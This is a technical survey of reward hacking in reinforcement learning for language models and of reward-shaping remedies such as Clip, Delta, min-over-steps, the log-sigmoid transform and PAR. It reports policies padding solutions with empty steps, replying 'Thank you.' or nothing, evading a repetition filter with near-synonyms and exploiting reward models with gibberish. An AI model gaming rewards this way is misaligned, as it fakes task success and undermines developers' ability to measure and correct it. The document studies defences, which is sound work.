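In dialogue, the reward model scores each response once, so a limit on the score also limits the total. Mathematical reasoning often uses a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write the objective as the expected value of R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K, where R_k is the reward for step k and K is the number of steps. Because the policy controls K, it can keep raising the total by adding steps until it reaches the maximum response length, even if no step can earn more than 1.

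Gao, Xu and colleagues observed this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained it with PPO on mathematics questions, using a KL weight of 0.1. The model received 5 points for a correct final answer, and for every step it also received the process reward model's score, which was at most 1.

The process reward model was trained on automatically generated labels. Another model tried eight times to complete a sample solution from each of its steps, and a step was labelled correct if at least one attempt reached the right answer. An empty step such as "Step done" can easily pass this test, because adding it to sound work doesn't prevent the other model from reaching the answer.

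Although a correct answer earned 5 points throughout training, the policy learned to write many short steps that did nothing. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which earned 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, but it never did the calculation. It went on to write steps such as "Step nothing", which still earned 0.13, and collected a total of 146.42. As its responses grew even longer, it wrote steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. Its accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, fell from 24.90% before training to 11.16% after one pass through the training data.

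Two common remedies, subtracting a penalty for each step and dividing the total reward by the number of steps, didn't reliably remove the incentive to pad solutions. Gao, Xu and colleagues padded correct solutions by adding nonsense steps or by repeating a middle step or the final sentence. With the penalty, some padded solutions still had higher totals than the originals. Averaging failed when they repeated the final sentence often enough, because the repeated sentence scored above the average and so raised it.

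### How Clip and Delta stop padding from paying

Let p_k be the process reward model's score for step k. Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed two ways to turn these scores into rewards, which they used separately and together. *Clip* sets a threshold η and gives step k the reward

min(p_k − η, 0).

With Clip, a step that reaches the threshold η earns nothing, and a weaker step loses points. Subtracting η is essential, because capping scores at η alone would still let each additional step earn up to η. After the subtraction, the total can never exceed zero, so the only way to improve it is to have fewer or smaller shortfalls.

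*Delta* rewards a step with the difference between its score and the next step's score:

- p_k − p_(k+1) for every step before the second-to-last,
- p_(K−1) for the second-to-last step,
- 0 for the last step, which the reward for a correct answer already covers.

PPO judges a step by the rewards from that step onwards. Starting at any step k before the last, these add up to

(p_k − p_(k+1)) + (p_(k+1) − p_(k+2)) + … + (p_(K−2) − p_(K−1)) + p_(K−1) = p_k.

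Each later score is added once and subtracted once, so the total for the whole solution is p₁, however many steps follow.

For example, suppose a four-step solution has scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and the policy inserts five empty steps before the last one. The process rewards add up as follows, with η = 0.8.

| | Original solution | Five empty steps scoring 0.9 | Five empty steps scoring 0.2 |
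|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3.3 | 7.8 | 4.3 |
| Clip | −0.1 | −0.1 | −3.1 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Clip, then Delta | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the plain sum, padding raises the total even when the reward model rates the empty steps as poor. A wrong solution made of ten empty steps scoring 0.9 each gets 9 points, more than the 8.3 points for the original solution and its correct answer. With Clip, padding adds nothing if the reward model overrates it and lowers the total if the reward model rates it as poor. With Delta, the number of steps does not affect the total.

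Delta does not correct the scores themselves. Since the rewards from step k onwards add up to p_k, PPO still favours an empty step scoring 0.95 over a useful one scoring 0.75 at the same point in a solution, unless the empty step makes a correct final answer less likely. Applying Clip first reduces this problem. With η = 0.7, both steps pass the threshold and receive the same value, and only steps below 0.7 are penalised. When Clip is used alone, shortfalls add up over all remaining steps, so a long solution has more chances to lose points than a short one.

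Gao, Xu and colleagues compared the variants by training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct for five passes through the training data. Every trained policy also received the reward for correct answers. The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set for greedy answers and answers sampled at random from the policy.

| Process reward added | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
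| None | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Plain scores, after epoch 1 | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Normalised scores, after epoch 2 | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Normalised scores, after epoch 5 | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Clip and Delta both prevented the collapse, whereas normalising the scores only delayed it. But the policies trained with Clip or Delta did little better than the policy rewarded only for correct answers, and Clip alone did slightly worse on greedy answers. The best greedy result was 0.86 points higher than that policy's. On a test of 5,000 problems, a single accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so this gain could be due to chance.

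The researchers trained three 1.5-billion-parameter and three 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, each with and without the combined mechanism. On MATH, adding it raised sampled accuracy for all six models by 0.4 to 1.8 points, and this consistency makes the small benefit more credible. Greedy accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +0.9 points and fell for one model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, greedy accuracy also fell slightly for one 7-billion-parameter model.

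The paper also reports a much larger gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, whose sampled accuracy on MATH rose from 52.76% to 81.22%. Little of this gain came from Clip or Delta, since training on correct answers alone had already raised accuracy to 79.95%. The original model tended to produce strange characters when sampled, and either form of training largely fixed this.

### Using the worst step instead of the sum

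Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the collapse on adding up step rewards. When people use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they usually rank each solution by its lowest-scoring step, because one wrong step can ruin a proof. Cheng and colleagues trained the policy on the same quantity. If step w has the lowest reward, the return from step t, meaning the value that training assigns to it, is

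min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

The steps up to and including the worst one share the credit or blame for its reward, and later steps get none. The return is the lowest step reward, so it stays within the range of a single step's reward, and padding the solution with extra steps cannot raise it.

In practice, the researchers multiply each reward by a weight and leave the rest of the training code unchanged. The weight for step i is exp(−r_i/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all steps. As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step receives all the weight. At higher temperatures, the method only approximates the minimum, so padding raises the total slightly. In the four-step example, at T = 0.1, adding five empty steps that score 0.9 raises the total from 0.76 to 0.80. The total stays below 0.9 however many such steps the policy adds. The researchers tried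 three temperatures, and 0.1 gave the best average score, 45.6, compared with 42.8 for both 0.01 and 1.

One example solution shows how the two rules assign credit differently. It had nine steps, of which the first three were planning and the fifth contained the first error. Under the sum rule, the first planning step had a return of +2.54, and the seventh step, which was also wrong, had −1.24. The policy could therefore increase its reward by planning more and calculating less, and it learned to describe a method without carrying it out. Under the minimum rule, approximated at T = 1, every step had a negative return, and the first error had the lowest, −0.32.

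Cheng and colleagues tested both the sum and the minimum on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using about 8,000 MATH problems. They trained some policies on process rewards alone and others on process rewards plus a correctness reward for a random tenth of the problems. With the sum, both kinds of policy collapsed at step 25. By step 80, their average score on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30, below the original model's 39.5. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. The best checkpoints averaged 49.3 with process rewards alone and 53.3 with the correctness reward added, compared with 48.3 for a policy trained only on correctness rewards for all problems. Policies with process rewards needed about 30% as many training steps as the correctness-only policy to reach the same accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

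The collapse is stronger evidence than the lead at the end. The policy that averaged 53.3 got almost all of its lead from AMC23, a 40-problem benchmark on which it scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60%. Without AMC23, the three policies average 45.4, 46.0 and 45.3. Combining the two rewards also gave the other two models their best averages, 2 to 3 points above the better single reward. The researchers reported each run's best saved checkpoint, which favours runs that peak and then decline.

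Averaging is another way to keep the total within the range of one step's reward. *LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewards a policy for quoting useful passages from a long document. It gives each passage at most 1 point and averages over all distinct quotations. In tests that hid one fact in a long text, the policy's reasoning remained about as long as that of a policy trained only on final answers. A variant also clips each passage's reward from below at −1, which limits extreme negative values but does nothing against overrated passages.

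Bounding the total reward also doesn't prevent the opposite exploit, in which the policy writes too little. In every run that Cheng and colleagues trained on process rewards alone, the policy eventually learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to return nothing. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B this happened at about training step 270, when correctness dropped sharply while process reward rose. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a polite phrase can't reflect the missing solution that should follow. If a reply has only one step and that step scores highly, its minimum score is also high. Clip and Delta give a one-step reply a process reward of zero or less, but they don't prevent the exploit by themselves, because the incentive to solve the problem comes from the reward for a correct answer.

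The policy can also exploit the way the code counts steps. Cheng and colleagues split solutions into steps at blank lines and compared each response with others to the same prompt. One version subtracted a baseline, the other responses' average step reward, once for every step, so solutions with more steps lost more. The policy responded by leaving out blank lines and writing its whole solution as one step. The researchers fixed this by subtracting the baseline per token and scaling it by the maximum response length, which removed the penalty for extra steps.

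Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent the empty replies in the main experiments. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B with doubled process rewards, however, some long and highly repetitive responses began to pass the answer checker at step 361, and training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the reward from responses that a repetition measure flagged did not help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the measure missed.

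## The log-sigmoid transform with a reference response

Clipping leaves the height of the limit and the shape of the reward below it to trial and error. A reward model's training data don't settle the shape, because any strictly increasing transform of the score ranks responses in the same order. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a shape from a definition of what training should achieve. They train the policy on

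u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the *reference reward*, the score of a comparison response to the same prompt. The difference inside the sigmoid is the *centred reward*.

### Deriving the transform

Suppose each response to a prompt has some probability of being good. Wang and colleagues want the policy to behave like the reference model conditioned on giving a good response. By Bayes' rule, this conditioned model is

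p(y | x, good) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · p(good | x, y).

The target policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by the chance that the response is good, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Raising that chance to the power 1/β controls the strength of the change. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is the chance that ten independent judges would all call the response good.

Training with a KL penalty has the optimal policy π_ref(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/β), again rescaled. The two expressions match when exp(u) equals the chance of being good, so the right reward is

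u(x, y) = log p(good | x, y).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) had already linked KL penalties to conditioning, describing the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. Wang and colleagues worked out the reward for which that evidence is "this response is good".

Wang and colleagues still needed to turn a reward model's score, r, into the probability that a response is good. If labellers had marked single responses as good or bad, the score would be the log-odds of "good", and the probability would be σ(r). But labellers usually compare responses, and a Bradley-Terry model turns only the difference between two scores into a probability. Wang and colleagues therefore call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The probability that it is good is then σ(r − r_ref), and the transform is the logarithm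 of that probability.

Applying the log-sigmoid to the raw score would not work, because each prompt's scores carry an arbitrary offset. If two responses score −1 and 1, their log-sigmoids differ by 1.0. Adding 5 to both scores shrinks that difference to 0.016, while subtracting 5 increases it to 1.98. The policy's incentive to choose the better response could therefore vary more than a hundredfold with the offset alone. The reference reward has the same offset, so subtracting it from the score before applying the log-sigmoid cancels the offset.

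### Diminishing returns above the reference

The slope of the transform equals the chance that the reference response would win a comparison with the policy's response. Far below the reference reward, the slope is close to 1, so the policy gains about as much from an improvement as it would under the raw reward. The slope is 0.5 at the reference reward and about 0.05 three points above it.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, the raw reward multiplies the relative probability of the better one by about 10, because its odds of winning are about ten times higher. The transformed reward multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. People would hardly notice the difference between two such responses, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

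The contrast is much larger at the KL weights used in training. In the helpfulness experiments, β ranged from about 0.09 to 0.29 with the raw reward and from about 0.02 to 0.14 with the transform. Across those ranges, the same step from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the optimal policy's relative probability by 3,300 to 250 billion under the raw reward, and by 1.07 to 1.56 under the transform.

How well the transform protects against an exploit depends on the reference reward. In the earlier example, a weak answer, a sound answer and a rare exploit had rewards of 2, 5 and 12, and the reference model produced them 50%, 49.99% and 0.01% of the time. With the transform, the optimal policy is as follows.

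| | Weak answer | Sound answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference reward 5, β = 1 | 8.7% | 91.3% | 0.04% |
| Reference reward 5, β = 0.1 | 0% | 83.1% | 16.9% |
| Reference reward 2, β = 1 | 34.4% | 65.6% | 0.01% |
| Reference reward 2, β = 0.1 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.03% |

With a reference reward of 5, the sound answer's reward equals the reference, so it has a 50% chance of being good, while the exploit's chance is nearly 100%. At β = 0.1, that factor of two is raised to the tenth power, which makes the exploit about a thousand times more likely relative to the sound answer. With a reference reward of 2, the sound answer is already on the flat part of the curve, so the exploit gains little advantage over it. The drawback is that at β = 1 the policy still gives the weak answer a third of the time. Under the raw reward at β = 0.1, the policy would almost always give the exploit.

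Wang and colleagues advise choosing a reference that represents a good response, that the policy can reach, and around which the reward model still makes meaningful predictions. Their default is the 85th percentile of the reward scores for the reference model's responses to the prompt.

The transformed reward never exceeds 0, but it has no lower bound. For example, a response 20 points worse than the reference gets about −20. The upper bound means the reward has no heavy upper tail, which rules out the catastrophic case that Kwa and colleagues described. But the earlier limit on how much proxy reward a policy can gain no longer applies, because it depends on the width of the reward's range, which is now infinite. PPO's critic also still has to predict occasional large negative rewards.

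### Tests on helpful and harmless dialogue

Wang and colleagues tested the transform on Anthropic's public comparisons of dialogue responses, with about 44,000 pairs judged for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each set to train a reward model from T5-base (220 million parameters) and the other half for reinforcement learning. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google language model, first fine-tuned on the preferred helpful responses. They ran PPO for 20,000 steps at six to eight KL weights for each reward to compare policies at similar distances from the starting model.

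The reference reward differed by task. For harmlessness, they scored variations of "I can't answer that", since a refusal is harmless enough. No stock reply is helpful enough, so for helpfulness they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the fine-tuned model and estimated the 85th percentile of the scores. They estimated it by training two small models to predict the mean and standard deviation for each prompt and treating the scores as normally distributed.

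Two models that were not used to train the policy judged its responses. One was T5-XXL, a much larger reward model trained on the same preference data. A response counted as a win if T5-XXL scored it above the 85th percentile of the fine-tuned model's responses for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The other was a larger PaLM 2 model, prompted to choose between the policy's response and a random one from the fine-tuned model. It judged each pair eight times in each order, and the winner was decided by majority vote.

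According to both judges, policies trained on the transformed reward had higher win rates at every KL level, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Their proxy rewards were also more tightly grouped at roughly equal KL divergence, with fewer very high scores and fewer very low ones. Fewer very low scores means training neglected fewer prompts. This fits the shape of the transform, which rewards improvement more on prompts the policy handles badly than on those it already handles well.

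The transform also substantially reduced two specific exploits. Policies trained on the raw helpfulness reward tended to format their answers as lists, and those trained on the raw harmlessness reward repeatedly told users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer.

The T5-XXL results are the weaker part of this evidence. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of reward-model ensembles, reports that several reward models can share the same errors, so a policy can exploit all of them. T5-XXL may therefore overrate some of the same responses as T5-base. The T5-XXL helpfulness test also resembles the training target, because the transform rewards a policy for passing the 85th percentile but gives little extra reward beyond it. Wang and colleagues say that other percentiles gave consistent results, and the PaLM 2 judge used no such threshold.

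The log-sigmoid transform has an advantage over the raw reward, but a plain sigmoid of the centred reward did better in a later comparison. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports win rates of 47.56% for the log-sigmoid transform and 70.81% for the plain sigmoid.

### Why neither half works alone

Wang and colleagues also tested centring and the log-sigmoid separately on the helpfulness task. Neither improved on the raw reward.

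Centring alone replaces r with r − r_ref. This subtracts the same amount from every response to a prompt, so the differences between their rewards stay the same, and so does the optimal policy. For example, an exploit that scored seven points more than a sound answer before centring still does afterwards.

Using the log-sigmoid alone is equivalent to setting the reference reward to zero for every prompt, and it made results worse. Because the offsets differ between prompts, zero is too high for some and too low for others. If all of a prompt's scores are far below zero, the curve is almost a straight line there and the transform has almost no effect. If they are far above zero, even poor responses fall on the flat part of the curve, so the policy gains little reward by improving.

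*SHIFT* (2026) reports a similar problem in video generation. The researchers trained a video model on a classifier's output, measuring each video's reward against the average of its group. When they put this output through an uncentred sigmoid, most rewards ended up near 0 or 1, differences within a group almost vanished and training effectively stalled. They went back to the raw output and clipped the differences from the group average instead.

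Standard GRPO can also undo the flattening, because it rescales every group's rewards to the same spread. The tiny differences that the transform was meant to suppress then affect training again.

### Adding rewards as a logical AND

Developers often want a response to be both helpful and harmless, and the usual method is a weighted sum of two reward models' scores. A very high score on one can then make up for a poor score on the other. The log-sigmoid transform changes what the sum means, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities inside them:

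log σ(r_A − r_A,ref) + log σ(r_B − r_B,ref) = log [p(good on A) · p(good on B)].

This product is the probability that the response is good on both properties if the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and response, which Wang and colleagues explicitly assume. Independence here means that, once the prompt and response are fixed, knowing whether people judge the response helpful gives no further information about whether they judge it harmless. Helpfulness and harmlessness can still be related across responses, where they often conflict.

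In their example, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both properties, and another does so 45% of the time on A and 99% on B. Their raw sums are equal because their odds of winning have the same product, 9 · 9 = 81 for the first and 9/11 · 99 = 81 for the second. The transformed sum depends instead on the product of the win probabilities, which is 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81 for the first and 0.45 · 0.99 ≈ 0.446 for the second. At β = 1, this multiplies the likelihood of the first response relative to the second by about 1.8.

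The independence assumption matters little here. Whatever the dependence between the two judgements, the balanced response has an 80% to 90% chance of being good on both properties, and the lopsided one has a 44% to 45% chance. The true ratio of these chances is between about 1.8 and 2.05. The assumption matters more when the chances for each property are moderate. If each is 50%, the chance that a response is good on both can be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

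To test the combined reward, Wang and colleagues counted a win only when T5-XXL scored a response above the fine-tuned model's median on both properties. They compared the transformed sum with the weighted raw sums that did best on this measure. For reinforcement learning, the best raw sum gave helpfulness a weight of 0.6, and the transformed sum used the 75th percentile as its helpfulness reference. They also tried best-of-n sampling with up to 191 responses, using the median as the reference for both properties.

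The best-of-n test isolates the effect of combining the rewards as a logical AND. With one reward model, the transform cannot change which response scores highest, so any difference with two must come from how the rewards combine. The transformed sum won more often in this test, and its responses had more balanced scores. In reinforcement learning, it also did better at low KL divergence, where policies had little opportunity to exploit the reward models. At high KL divergence, the raw sum's results fell and the gap widened. Policies trained on the raw sum had pushed their harmlessness scores very high, then compensated by exploiting the helpfulness model more.

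*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) raises doubts about how much of such gains comes from flattening high scores. They trained Gemma 2B, a small open model, on a helpfulness reward plus a transformed harmlessness reward. Harmlessness scores below a threshold counted double, and above it the reward grew only with the logarithm of the score. A larger Gemma model judged the resulting policy against one trained on the untransformed sum of the two rewards. Excluding ties, it preferred the first policy in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons.

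Making the reward linear again above the threshold changed the win rates only modestly, to 65% for harmlessness and 60% for helpfulness. Removing the doubling below the threshold did far more damage. The policy began to dodge questions, and its helpfulness win rate fell to 7%. This suggests that punishing bad responses mattered more than capping good ones, although it is odd that flattening high harmlessness scores would by itself make answers more evasive. The experiment also used a threshold of zero for every prompt, so it kept the arbitrary offsets that Wang and colleagues removed.

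### Contrastive rewards: centring without squashing

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, reported clear gains from centring the reward alone. Before training, they sampled up to five responses to each prompt from the SFT model and scored them. During PPO, they subtracted the average of those scores from each new response's score.

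They compared the transform with ordinary PPO on Llama 7B. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and human annotators decided the pairs where its two judgments disagreed or it declared a tie. The transform's wins exceeded its losses by 17.7 percentage points on harmless dialogue, 28 on summaries and 6.1 on a separate safety dataset. For helpful dialogue, the paper gives 23 points in one table and 18.5 in another. The dialogue and summary tests used 100 prompts each, so those margins have standard errors of roughly 7 to 9 points.

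Results on other measures were less consistent. On the safety dataset, one independent reward model rated the contrastive policy higher 51.8% of the time and another 76.3%. With Mistral-7B as the starting model, training with contrastive rewards produced a score of 6.90 on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, compared with 6.88 for ordinary PPO. On a set of adversarial prompts, however, the share of successful attacks fell from 11.6% to 4.3%.

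Shen and colleagues support the method with a theorem for rewards of 0 or 1. Let c₀ be the chance that the reward model accepts a bad response and c₁ the chance that it rejects a good one. The average contrastive reward is then supposed to equal

(1 − c₀ − c₁) · P(the two rewards differ) · (2 · P(the response is good) − 1).

They take this to show that the method gives less weight to prompts on which the reward model is unreliable or the task is hard, but the formula does not hold in general. Suppose the reward model never errs, the policy gives a good response half the time, and the SFT model independently does so 20% of the time. The average difference is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, but the formula gives 0. The proof assumes that the two rewards agree equally often whether the policy's response is good or bad, which is false here. In any case, centring does not change the optimal policy, so the gains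 must come from how training proceeds.

Variance reduction, which Shen and colleagues list among the benefits, is one possible explanation. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the response leaves the average update unchanged but can make individual updates less noisy. PPO's critic already provides such a baseline, but centring could still help because the critic no longer has to learn each prompt's offset. With one baseline sample, the margin over PPO was only about 3 points on helpful dialogue and on summaries. It grew with three and five samples, as one would expect if a single score is a noisy estimate of the offset.

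Baselines can also affect training in ways unrelated to variance. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) found that the noise of the updates does not by itself explain how a policy learns. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2023) proved a sharper result for the natural policy gradient algorithm. If all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, every sampled action becomes more likely, even a poor one, so a few unlucky draws can permanently lock the policy into a poor choice. Subtracting the policy's average reward prevents this by making the updates less aggressive, although their variance remains unbounded. The theorems cover small problems with a finite set of actions, and PPO's own limits on each update may already provide some of the same protection.

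A change in reward scale could also explain the gains. Shen and colleagues started from PPO code that divided rewards by a running standard deviation. The standard deviation kept growing, which shrank the rewards, and they found that removing the division improved results. They then multiplied the centred reward by the ratio of the average raw reward to the average centred reward, while keeping the KL weight at 0.05. If the raw average is 4 and the centred average is 0.5, this multiplies the reward by 8, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as cutting the KL weight to about 0.006. The contrastive policies may therefore have moved further from the SFT model than the PPO policies did.

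Wang and colleagues compared policies across a range of KL levels after training had converged and found no gain from centring alone. A benefit from faster learning or a weaker effective KL penalty would appear in the experiment by Shen and colleagues but disappear in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Variance reduction could explain the faster learning, but a comparison of contrastive and ordinary PPO at equal KL divergence would first have to rule out the change of scale.

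## Clipping, rescaling and a sigmoid compared in one training set-up

Wang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues may have disagreed about centring because their experiments differed in reward scale, KL weight and other training details. Fu and colleagues removed most of these differences by training the same policy on many versions of the reward, with the same prompts and PPO settings. They compared the log-sigmoid transform with several simpler limits and with their own transform, Preference as Reward (PAR).

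### The rewards under comparison

Let r be the reward model's score for a response. Ordinary, unshaped PPO trains on r itself. The alternatives are:

- *Running-range clipping*: clip(r, μ − s, μ + s), where μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, which the code updates during training.
- *Standardising*: (r − μ)/s.
- *Min-max rescaling*: (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min), using the running minimum and maximum.
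- *A fixed ceiling*: min(r, 5).
- *The log-sigmoid transform*: log σ(r − r_ref), with the 85th percentile of the SFT model's scores as the reference reward.
- *PAR*: the average of σ(r − r_ref) over M responses from the SFT model to the same prompt, with M = 10 by default.

PAR drops the logarithm, so its reward is the reward model's estimate of how often the response would beat the SFT model's answers. This reward lies between 0 and 1, and equals 0.5 when the policy's response and the reference response get the same score.

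PAR and the log-sigmoid transform flatten almost identically far above the reference but differ greatly below it. The table shows how much each reward rises per extra point of raw score, for a single reference response.

| Raw score minus reference | PAR reward | Rise per point, PAR | Rise per point, log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
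| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

PAR barely rewards the policy for making a terrible response slightly better. This could be a weakness, because Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that weakening the penalty for bad responses did more damage than removing the limit on rewards for good ones. It matters less when training starts from the SFT model, because that model also generates the reference responses, so few responses initially score far below them.

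### Two design rules and the critic

Fu and colleagues derive PAR from two rules. The reward should be bounded, and it should grow quickly at first and then level off. They argue for a bound because very high scores stop tracking quality and make the critic harder to train. They base the second rule on their observation that raising low scores is much safer than raising high ones. An earlier version of the paper listed centring as a third rule, to remove each prompt's arbitrary offset.

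PPO trains the critic to minimise the squared error between its prediction and the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. If the critic's predictions are always 10% too low, the squared error is 0.01 for a return of 1 and 4 for a return of 20. PPO calculates each token's advantage from these predictions, so large errors in them make the advantages noisy and can push the policy too far in one update. Keeping the reward between 0 and 1 limits these errors by keeping the returns small.

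The training curves show a steadier critic loss under PAR than under the unshaped reward. But squared error depends on the scale of the reward, so dividing every reward by 10 would divide the loss by 100 even if the critic's predictions were no better relative to the returns. The curves would be more convincing if they showed the error as a share of the variance in returns. The PPO code also standardises the advantages in each batch, which already prevents large rewards from making every update larger. A bound still helps with single extreme scores, which can dominate a batch even after standardisation.

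Fu and colleagues also prove that a bounded reward limits the variance in training to 1/(1 − γ)², where the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the return is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so its variance can't exceed the square of that. At the paper's γ of 0.999, the limit is one million, which is far too loose to explain why training was stable. An earlier version of the paper gave γ as 1, which makes the limit infinite.

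The policy receives the PAR reward only once, at the last token, so this part of the return lies between 0 and 1. Its variance is therefore at most 0.25, which is a much tighter limit. The KL penalty on each token adds further variance, which shaping the score does not limit.

### Results after one pass through the data

The main experiment used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and about 33,000 examples filtered from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with a preferred and a rejected response. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses to obtain the SFT model, and trained a reward model that picked the preferred response about 70% of the time on test data. They then ran PPO for one epoch (one pass through the prompts) with a KL weight of 0.005. In every run, they subtracted 0.01 from the raw score for each token beyond 300.

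Three more methods in the comparison change the reward model. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, here five trained with different learning rates and random seeds. ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues proposed, separates length from quality. The third method adds a penalty on squared scores to the reward model's training loss, which discourages extreme scores.

The language model DeepSeek-V3 judged each trained policy's answers against the SFT model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of about 800 instructions. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers. DeepSeek-V3 also scored each policy's answers from 0 to 10 on MT-Bench.

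| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | MT-Bench | Length relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50.0% | 50.0% | 4.56 | 1.0 |
| Unshaped reward | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.93 | 2.2 |
| Running-range clipping | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.26 | 3.4 |
| Standardising | 0.03% | 0.1% | 1.51 | 3.5 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 53.8% | 4.82 | 1.7 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 70.9% | 4.88 | 1.3 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 75.4% | 5.06 | 1.3 |
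| WARM | 60.7% | 63.2% | 4.73 | 1.2 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.36 | 4.1 |
| Penalty on squared scores | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.45 | 2.1 |

A policy with a win rate near zero had become useless. When asked to outline a presentation on chip design in aerospace and defence, the policy trained on the unshaped reward began with "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads". A larger model, Llama3-8B, failed in a similar way when asked how creative leaders can keep their decisions in line with their organisation's values. It produced a string of terms about encrypted logs, blockchain timestamps and SharePoint backups.

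Surprisingly, ODIN produced the longest answers in this comparison, even though Chen, Zhu and colleagues designed it to stop answers from growing. Removing length from the score evidently did not remove whatever else this policy was exploiting.

The gap between the methods that collapsed and those that didn't is far too large to be due to chance. The order among the best methods is less certain. With about 800 instructions, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and a second training run with another random seed could change the result further. PAR leads min-max rescaling by 3.8 points with length control and 4.4 without, although Fu and colleagues claim in their abstract that it leads competing methods by at least 5 points. Their human check on 200 examples is enough to confirm a collapse, but its standard error can reach 3.5 points, about as large as PAR's lead over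 min-max.

The test also suits PAR, because PAR trains the policy to beat the SFT model as judged by the reward model, and the win rate measures how often the policy beats the same SFT model as judged by DeepSeek-V3. On MT-Bench, which doesn't use that comparison, PAR still comes first, but the log-sigmoid transform moves ahead of WARM and scores above the SFT model. The log-sigmoid transform therefore looks worse on its length-controlled win rate of 47.6% than on the other two measures.

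### Why clipping failed and min-max rescaling worked

A clipping range that follows the policy's own scores limits the policy only briefly, because the range rises with the scores. If the running mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, rewards are capped at 3. Once the policy scores 6 on average, the cap is about 7. The fixed ceiling stayed at 5, and Fu and colleagues found that lowering such a ceiling reduced exploitation. The failure of running-range clipping in the table is therefore not evidence against a fixed ceiling.

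Subtracting the length penalty before clipping may have contributed to the growth in answer length. With a ceiling of 7, a response scoring 12 can run 500 tokens over the 300-token allowance, lose 5 points and still get the maximum reward. PAR has a milder version of this problem. A response eight points above its reference loses only 0.006 of PAR reward for 300 extra tokens. Answers grew just as much with standardising, which has no ceiling, so this can't be the only cause.

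The two design rules explain min-max rescaling less well. It bounds the reward, but it is linear, so it never levels off, and it doesn't centre the reward for each prompt. It does reduce the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty. If scores have ranged from −5 to 15, min-max rescaling divides them by 20, so a KL weight of 0.005 has the same effect as a KL weight of 0.1 with raw scores.

Standardising has the same effect, but a smaller one, because it divides by the standard deviation rather than the range. In a normally distributed sample of this size, the range is about eight standard deviations, so min-max would strengthen the KL penalty about eight times as much as standardising does. That could explain why one run succeeded and the other collapsed, although both methods rescale the scores linearly.

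PAR also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Its reward rises by at most 0.25 per point of raw score, so a KL weight of 0.005 is equivalent to a weight of at least 0.02 with the raw score as the reward. At three points above the reference, the equivalent weight is about 0.11. Unlike min-max, PAR makes the penalty relatively strong where scores are high and weaker where the policy still scores below the reference.

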